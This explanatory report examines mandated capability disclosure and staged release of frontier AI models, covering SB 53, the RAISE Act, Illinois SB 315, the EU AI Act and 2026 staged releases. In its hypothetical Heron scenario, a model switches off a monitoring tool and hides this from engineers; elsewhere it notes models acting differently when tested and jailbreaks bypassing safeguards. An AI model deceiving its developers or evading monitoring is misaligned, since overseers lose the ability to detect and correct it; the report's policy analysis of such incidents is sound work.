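# Mandated capability disclosure and staged release of frontier AI systems

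## What are capability disclosure and staged release?

Capability disclosure and staged release are two policies for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under capability disclosure, a developer tells the public, a regulator or its rivals what a model can do, such as how well it writes software or how often it succeeds in breaking into a test network. Under staged release, the developer releases the model in steps, adding users or functions each time, instead of all at once. AI companies already do a good deal of both voluntarily, and a few laws, such as California's SB 53, require some capability disclosure. A mandate would make more of both compulsory.

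Capability disclosure and staged release are often used together because developers tend to use test results to decide who gets a model next, but either can be done without the other. A company could publish all its test results and release the model to everyone on the same day, or it could release the model in stages without disclosing what its tests found.

### Frontier models, tests and thresholds

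A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. This definition is hard to write into law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could plausibly pose severe risks to public safety, but it offered no wording precise enough to enforce and warned that the category would change over time. Some later definitions use a time window instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. If progress stalled, eventually no model would meet the Forum's definition, because no new model would beat the old ones. The one-year rule can miss a model that scores poorly in general but is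 dangerous in one field.

Regulators have often preferred to set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the link between compute and capability changes as training methods become more efficient. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed compute threshold and instead lets the definition of the frontier vary with a model's tools and permissions.

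A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ties a capability to "specific conditions". A model that fails to break into a practice network on one attempt may succeed with better tools, more computing power and ten attempts. A version that refuses dangerous requests will look weaker than the same model with its refusals switched off. A capability level therefore means little without details of the test and set-up. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

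A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer has promised to act. The evaluation organisation METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine of them. Each company still decides whether to set a threshold and where to put it. OpenAI's policy has two. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, while a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.5 High in April 2026, added safeguards, opened a programme of trusted access and published a system card, the document in which a developer reports its test results. GPT-5.5 had completed a demanding cyberattack exercise in two of ten attempts.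 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber capability, so the model triggered no requirements under it.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a working model, whether or not the model is later released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the system is not yet operational. An internally deployed model does work such as writing the company's code or running experiments for the next model. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and they can give a model permissions no outside customer would get, such as access to private code or the ability to start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. If so, a rule that applies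 only from public release would not cover this early use.

### Who learns what, and when

The effect of a disclosure depends on who receives it and at what stage of the model's development or release. Suppose a company, Alder, is training a model called Heron. In March, an early version takes over a simulated office network without help in seven of ten attempts, while the best public model succeeds in one. Alder's engineers start using Heron for their own work in April, and the company plans a general release in September. Its closest rival, Birch, is about four months behind and doesn't know it.

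Alder could report the result in March, but only to a regulator. The regulator could then press for better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), send its own testers, or quietly warn the operators of power grids. Birch and any criminals would learn nothing. Only a report this early would reach an outsider before internal deployment begins. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and independent research, but a model in internal use, as Kwon and Casper stress, produces no such signals, so regulators know only what the company chooses to tell them. The weakness of this option is that it relies on the regulator to understand the result, check it and keep it secret.

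If Birch gets the same news in March, it learns that the capability is possible and that Alder achieved it first. Birch might then spend more money, or it might decide that it can't catch up and take more time over its own tests. We can't tell by intuition which is more likely.

If the public is told in March, Birch and the criminals find out too. A hospital's head of security learns that attacks of this kind are coming and can make long-delayed repairs sooner, though without Heron she can't tell which flaws it would find. Attackers learn what is possible, but not how to do it.

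By August much of this has changed. The regulator can still alter the terms of the release, and defenders have a few weeks to prepare. Birch has less time to react before it can study Heron for itself. But Alder's engineers have been using the model since April, so problems inside the company have had four months to occur. By October anyone with an account can discover much of what Heron does, and a report can no longer give anyone a head start. It can still describe what outsiders can't see, such as incidents, patterns of misuse and results with the safeguards off, and it can guide repairs and the next model.

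Disclosure can also be detailed or coarse. Alder might give the regulator full test records but tell the public only that Heron has crossed a threshold. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses the example of a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives but reveals nothing else about the contents. A coarse signal protects trade secrets and gives attackers little useful information, but the public has to trust whoever designed the tests.

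### The steps of a staged release

A full staged release of Heron would run roughly as follows.

| Step | Who uses Heron | What Alder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Alder's own staff, often with fewer safeguards | Retrain it, or never release it |
| Evaluators and government | Outside testers, a public safety institute | Repair what they find, or delay |
| Selected defenders | Firms and volunteers who maintain widely used software | Cut off a recipient, extend the head start |
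| Paying customers, with limits | Identified accounts, with some functions locked | Monitor use, cap it, revoke access |
| General access | Anyone with an account | The same, over far more users |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing about copies already made |

Pre-release access is use by evaluators, governments and selected defenders before general release. In practice, developers skip steps, merge them or stop partway, and most of the strongest models never reach the stage in the last row.

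Bengio and colleagues list staged release among the ways to reduce risk because it keeps more options open if misuse or unexpected harm appears. Releasing a model's weights openly removes the most options. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. People may therefore end up running a different version from the one that evaluators tested and passed.

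A staged release can also end early by accident. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted computers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

Staging, as described so far, determines which users of one model get it first, such as whether a software firm gets Heron before the general public does. Writers use the same words for sequencing among developers, so the two are easy to confuse. Sequencing determines whether Birch must wait for Alder, or may see Heron's results before it decides how much to spend on its own model. In game theory this is a question of move order, meaning whether players act at the same time or one after another, with later players seeing what earlier ones did. Staging works, where it works, by giving defenders a tool that attackers lack, while sequencing works by changing what a rival knows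 when it makes its choice. A regulator could impose either alone, but Alder's staging protects very little if Birch releases an equally capable model to everyone in July.

### GPT-2 and the ideas that followed

The usual example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and it could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited concerns about malicious uses and at first released only a much smaller model, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The small version had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. Anyone could download each version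 once it was out, so the stages differed in model size rather than in who had access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets the plan as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example for a while. During 2019, OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face, and a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had each held back large models of the same type. By November, when OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". The release showed that a company could carry out such a plan. It is much weaker evidence that the delay prevented harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything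 in February, and because larger models were already out by November.

Shevlane thought the debate after GPT-2 focused too narrowly on which files to publish and which to keep secret. A trained model is information that people can copy, but it is also a tool that people can use without having the file. His example of the problem with publishing files is DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers. They feared it would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't run the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, and those who did could use it however they liked. Withholding some of the information could not limit people to good uses. Shevlane's alternative, structured access, keeps the model on the developer's computers and lets people use it remotely. It requires controls on who can use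 the model and for what, as well as controls on modification so that users can't remove those restrictions. The developer can also withdraw access, which it cannot do once it has published the file.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed these options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. Towards the open end, outsiders can study and audit a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over risk. She found no standard interval between stages, and noted that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. She also raised a lasting objection, that whoever decides who gets access holds power over everyone else and is usually a large company.

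One answer is to have an outside body decide who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* earlier suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. Toh and Jain go further. They separate the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may obtain it, and they would have public bodies set the access rules for each class of system.

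### Why slow down or speak up at all?

Supporters give two reasons for these policies. The first is that they give defenders time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find it, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. If both receive a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps. If defenders receive it first, they have better tools than attackers for a while. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds that this works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before the public release and before attackers get a comparable model some other way. A state agency may be able to steal one, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software usually can't. Withholding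 may then delay the volunteer more than the agency.

The other reason is to make the race between developers less dangerous. A developer that fears coming second may cut short its tests or release early, and its rivals may do the same in response. Disclosure could reduce this pressure if the fear comes from a mistaken belief about who is ahead, but it could also alarm a company that had felt safe. Economists study this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which players spend resources they can't recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. The economists' arguments rest on three ideas.

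Private information is what one player knows and the others don't. Alder's includes at least what Heron can do and how much winning is worth to Alder, which is its private valuation. A duty to disclose capabilities reveals what Heron can do but not Alder's valuation, although Birch may guess at the valuation from what Alder spends. A theorem about revealing valuations therefore doesn't apply directly to a law about disclosing test scores.

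An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Every player may still dislike the result. If Alder and Birch are both rushing, neither can slow down alone without giving the other the lead, so both may keep rushing even if each would prefer that neither did.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. If criminals use Heron to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Commey represents this with a single number, the share of the harm that the developer bears. If that share is a tenth, Alder weighs the profit from an early release against a tenth of the damage. Users and defenders can also gain more from a release than they pay for it. A developer left to itself may therefore also hold a model back longer than the public would choose.

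## What does the law make developers disclose today?

Four laws require large developers to assess their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and report what they find, either to the public or to officials: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. In late 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's begin in two steps, in January 2027 and January 2028. None of the four laws requires a developer to publish its score on a test that someone else has chosen.

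### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53* (2025). The statute covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as a "large frontier developer" and must disclose more.

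A smaller developer above the compute threshold must still publish a limited transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer does not have to disclose whether the model can, for example, break into a computer network.

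A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

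The report is due before or when the developer deploys the model. The statute defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Internal use doesn't count either, because it involves no third party.

Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they handle catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must follow its framework but may change it at any time if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

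Developers send two other kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Every three months, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, though it can set another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

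The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller developer that published no transparency report would break the law but not face this penalty.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act nearly copies California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. But the text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's statute has no such phrase. A New York official could use those two words to reject a vague framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the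 RAISE Act* therefore slightly overstates the similarity when it calls the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws identical.

The larger differences are in reporting deadlines, penalties and registration. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report instead of 15 days, and the 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A first violation can cost a large developer $1 million and each later one $3 million. Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

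The disclosure statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. It includes nothing about any model unless the office asks for more. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The specific penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. The state might also pursue the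 million-dollar penalties, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

New York's office can also write rules, and it may consider extra reporting or publication requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency". This gives New York the easiest route of the three states to stricter capability disclosure. Without waiting for the legislature, the office could propose a rule requiring developers to report particular test results, although a company might challenge the rule in court.

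Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It was the third state law of this kind and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its thresholds, penalties and the 72-hour deadline match New York's. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every year.

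Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on its findings. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

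The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own framework, which is a narrower task than finding out what a model can do. An auditor might confirm that a company ran the tests it had promised and summarised them fairly, without repeating any of them. The Act requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable so that outsiders can verify claims about models more easily, but developers still write those summaries themselves.

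Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois transparency reports begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for the framework and the audit, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives that date for transparency reporting too. The statute sets a 2028 start for the framework and the audit but no separate date for the transparency report, so read literally, it requires the basic report from January 2027, when the Act takes effect. However, a large developer's report must also summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028. The gap may matter little in practice, since California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

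### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The heaviest apply to models above the "systemic risk" threshold of 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the American states' threshold, and there is no revenue test. A small company with a model at 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have the full European duties but none of the state ones, though it could try to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

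A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must keep technical documentation, including its evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to run evaluations using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents without undue delay. The public is entitled to much less, chiefly a summary of the content used for training.

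These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report. The report contains the evaluation results and samples of the model's inputs and outputs during testing, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores itself. Signatories must send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension for those that send an interim version. They publish summaries of these documents only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also sets deadlines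 for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

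### A measured capability level, or the developer's own account?

A large developer must summarise "the results of those assessments" in its transparency report, which is the closest the state laws come to requiring disclosure of a capability level. No state law specifies which test to run, how many attempts the model should get, which tools it may use, or whether its safeguards should be off, and a score means little without those details.

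Alder, for example, could report that Heron succeeded in seven of ten attempts and describe how the test was set up. Or it could write that Heron "reached our internal threshold for cyber capability, and we judge the remaining risk acceptable with our safeguards in place". Both summarise the result, and SB 53 does not clearly rule out the second. The second would be unlawful if it were materially false or misleading, but the statute excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

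California's legislature seems to have wanted more than its law requires. The law's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's contain almost the same words. The operative sections make reporting mandatory but do not set a standard. They list the topics that every developer must cover, so the reports will have similar outlines, but two developers may measure cyber capability with different tests that vary in difficulty. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the Californian, New York and European rules as requiring developers to disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks, which is a fair description of the state laws.

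Developers also choose their own thresholds. The state laws require a framework to describe the thresholds its developer uses, but they do not list capabilities that every framework must include. The laws would not by themselves fill a gap like the missing cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy. A company must keep the promises in its framework, which makes voluntary commitments enforceable but also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

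The definition of catastrophic risk limits disclosure further. On a literal reading, the cyberattack part covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that only makes a human hacker much faster could fall outside it. The definition also leaves out most capabilities that matter in a race between developers. Suppose Heron could do half the work of designing its successor. Alder's rival, Birch, would probably care about that more than any other result, but Alder would have to report it only if it bore on one of the three listed dangers.

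European law comes closer to requiring measurement. Article 55 requires evaluation, the technical documentation must include the results, and the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. The AI Office can therefore expect numbers and test conditions. But the provider still chooses most of the tests, and neither the public nor rivals have a right to see the scores.

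### Public reports and confidential filings

In the American states, the public receives the frameworks and transparency reports, and in Illinois it will also receive redacted audits. Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

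The summaries of internal-use risk and the incident reports are confidential, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. New York's exemption cites the wrong section for the internal-use summaries, apparently because the drafters kept California's numbering. Each state must publish an annual report with anonymised incident totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

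The internal-use summaries are the only routine filings that the state laws require on unreleased models. They could give officials early warning, but the duty is weak. A developer must summarise "any" assessment it has made, and the statutes don't specify what an assessment should measure. SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include the date staff began using a model, the permissions they gave it or its test scores. It also doesn't expressly empower the Office of Emergency Services to demand the work behind a summary. New York and Illinois are a little stricter, since a developer there needs the regulator's agreement to depart from quarterly filing.

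The three states also differ in what officials may share. California and Illinois expressly allow them to send incident reports to other parts of government. New York's office may also forward the internal-use summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state with no frontier AI law could then learn of risks that developers reported in New York.

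Authorities can also learn of dangers from a developer's employees. California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

### Duties before, at and after release

| Law | Before release | At release | After release | Waiting period or order of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
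| SB 53, California | Published framework; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 15 days | Public transparency report | Incident reports; a new transparency report for a substantially modified model | None |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As in California, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California | As in California, within 72 hours | None |
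| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | As in New York | As in New York, with machine-readable summaries | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | None |
| EU AI Act, with the Code for signatories | Notification to the Commission; evaluation and risk reduction; safety framework | Documentation; Model Report to the AI Office | Incident reports; updated documentation and Model Reports | None for the model itself |

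None of the state laws makes a developer wait before releasing a model. A company can publish its transparency report and release the model to the public at the same time. New York and Illinois require developers to register in order to operate there, but registration is only a filing, and no official has to approve a model before release. The European Code comes closest to a waiting period, because a signatory should have its safety framework settled at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. A company that already has a framework can meet that condition without delaying the release.

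No law sets an order of release either, whether among users or among developers. The Code mentions staged access as one safeguard a signatory might use, for example by starting with vetted users and widening access as evidence accumulates. In the American states, staging can become binding indirectly. If Alder promises in its framework to give defenders first access to any model above its cyber threshold, releasing Heron to everyone at once would violate the framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. Without that promise, Alder doesn't have to give defenders early access.

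### Heron under the four regimes

Suppose that in 2028, when all four regimes apply in full, Alder is training Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations. Alder has revenue of $2 billion and offices in all three states. It has signed the Code and plans to sell in Europe.

Alder makes its first filings before there is much to test. Once it knows that the training run will pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It has already filed disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and published its framework on its website. At this stage, officials know that a large model is coming but don't know what it can do.

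No law requires Alder to report the result of the March network test immediately. The result isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and Heron was doing what its testers had asked. Alder must follow its framework, which may now require tighter security, and must record the result for its later European documentation.

Alder's engineers start using Heron in April. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's guidance makes internal-use summaries due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. If Alder finishes its assessment of internal use on 31 March, New York should have a summary by 30 April. If it finishes on 3 April, the summary is due by 30 July, after the engineers have used Heron for over three months. In either case, the summary might not mention the network test, because it covers the risk from Alder's own use.

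In May, during ordinary work, Heron switches off a monitoring tool and hides this from the engineers. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring causes a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Alder itself must judge whether these conditions are met. If it decides they are, it must report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If Heron's weights were stolen in the same month, the theft would not be reportable in any of the three states unless someone died or was injured as a result. The European Code treats a theft of weights as a serious incident and requires a first report within five days, although it is less clear how this applies to a model that is not yet on the market.

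Outside evaluators test Heron in June. Because they receive it for evaluation, Alder has not deployed it and owes the public nothing yet.

In August Alder gives thirty software firms access to Heron so that they can find and repair flaws in their own products. This probably counts as deployment under the state laws, which would make the public transparency report due by the day the firms get access. If some of the firms are in the EU, the Model Report is probably due as well. The early stage of the release therefore brings public disclosure forward by a month. This gives some warning to defenders outside the programme, but also to Birch and anyone planning an attack. Alder can limit what all of them learn by keeping its summary vague.

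When Heron opens to everyone in September, the state laws require a new transparency report only if Alder has substantially modified the model since August. Alder's own framework defines what counts as a substantial modification. Under Illinois law, an auditor must check each year whether Alder followed that framework. The Act doesn't require an audit before each launch, however, so the findings on Heron may not appear until well into 2029.

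## How have frontier models been released in stages?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest new models to selected organisations first and to the public later, mainly because the models had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. No law required either company to do this, but from June the US government had a say in who got access and when.

| Model | First stage in 2026 | First users | What ended the stage |
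|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June | About 50 organisations; Anthropic invited about 150 more in June | Anthropic released a successor to the public with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI gave to the government | The government approved a wider release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September to the following week | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | OpenAI opened the model to its customers but held back the strongest cyber functions |

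### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. The company feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It set up a programme for defenders instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, which used the model to look for flaws in software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which mattered because the model was expensive to run, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

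Anthropic chose the partners itself. When it expanded the programme in June, it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The roughly 150 organisations described in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also had to meet the company's security requirements before they could use the model. These criteria explain why a power company or a browser maker would come first, but they are too loose for an excluded organisation to show that Anthropic was wrong to leave it out.

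They also favour very large companies, some of which compete with Anthropic. A programme meant to give defenders a head start also gave Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, early access to Anthropic's best model.

Anthropic set no end date for this stage and made wide release conditional on "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber capabilities. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public has never had general access to a Mythos model. In mid-November the latest one, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, was still available only to vetted organisations, although security teams and life scientists could apply for access.

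In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards differ between the public's version and the one for vetted defenders. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a technique for getting round the safeguards, may therefore gain some of the abilities that Anthropic meant to restrict. This became a serious problem within days of the release.

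### Executive Order 14409

By then the federal government had become involved. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order went through several versions. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one gave officials 90 days with each model, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* recounts. The signed order is voluntary and allows up to 30 days. It gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework with these steps:

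1. The agencies build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
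3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so the framework would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

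The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If the framework had existed in the spring, the government could have had access to Mythos Preview from 8 March, a month before Glasswing began and three months before the public got Fable 5. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's.

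It also gives no criteria for choosing the partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. A separate section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help government agencies and critical infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are much smaller than most of Anthropic's launch partners.

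The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but it does not remove their powers under other laws.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer". In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he argued that companies could complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He also said the framework was meant only for models with a significant jump in cyber capability, not for every new version. The order contains no such limit, although the classified threshold could have the same effect.

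Pre-release testing predated the order. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a federal testing body see their models early, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements. That body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The order mainly added the classified threshold, the NSA's role and the government's part in choosing who gets a model first. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the result as voluntary in form but backed by significant new institutions.

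### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days when, on Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

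Accounts of the suspension give its length as 18 or 19 days, depending on what they count. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and users regained Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) uses the 19-day figure in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, after the government approved their access.

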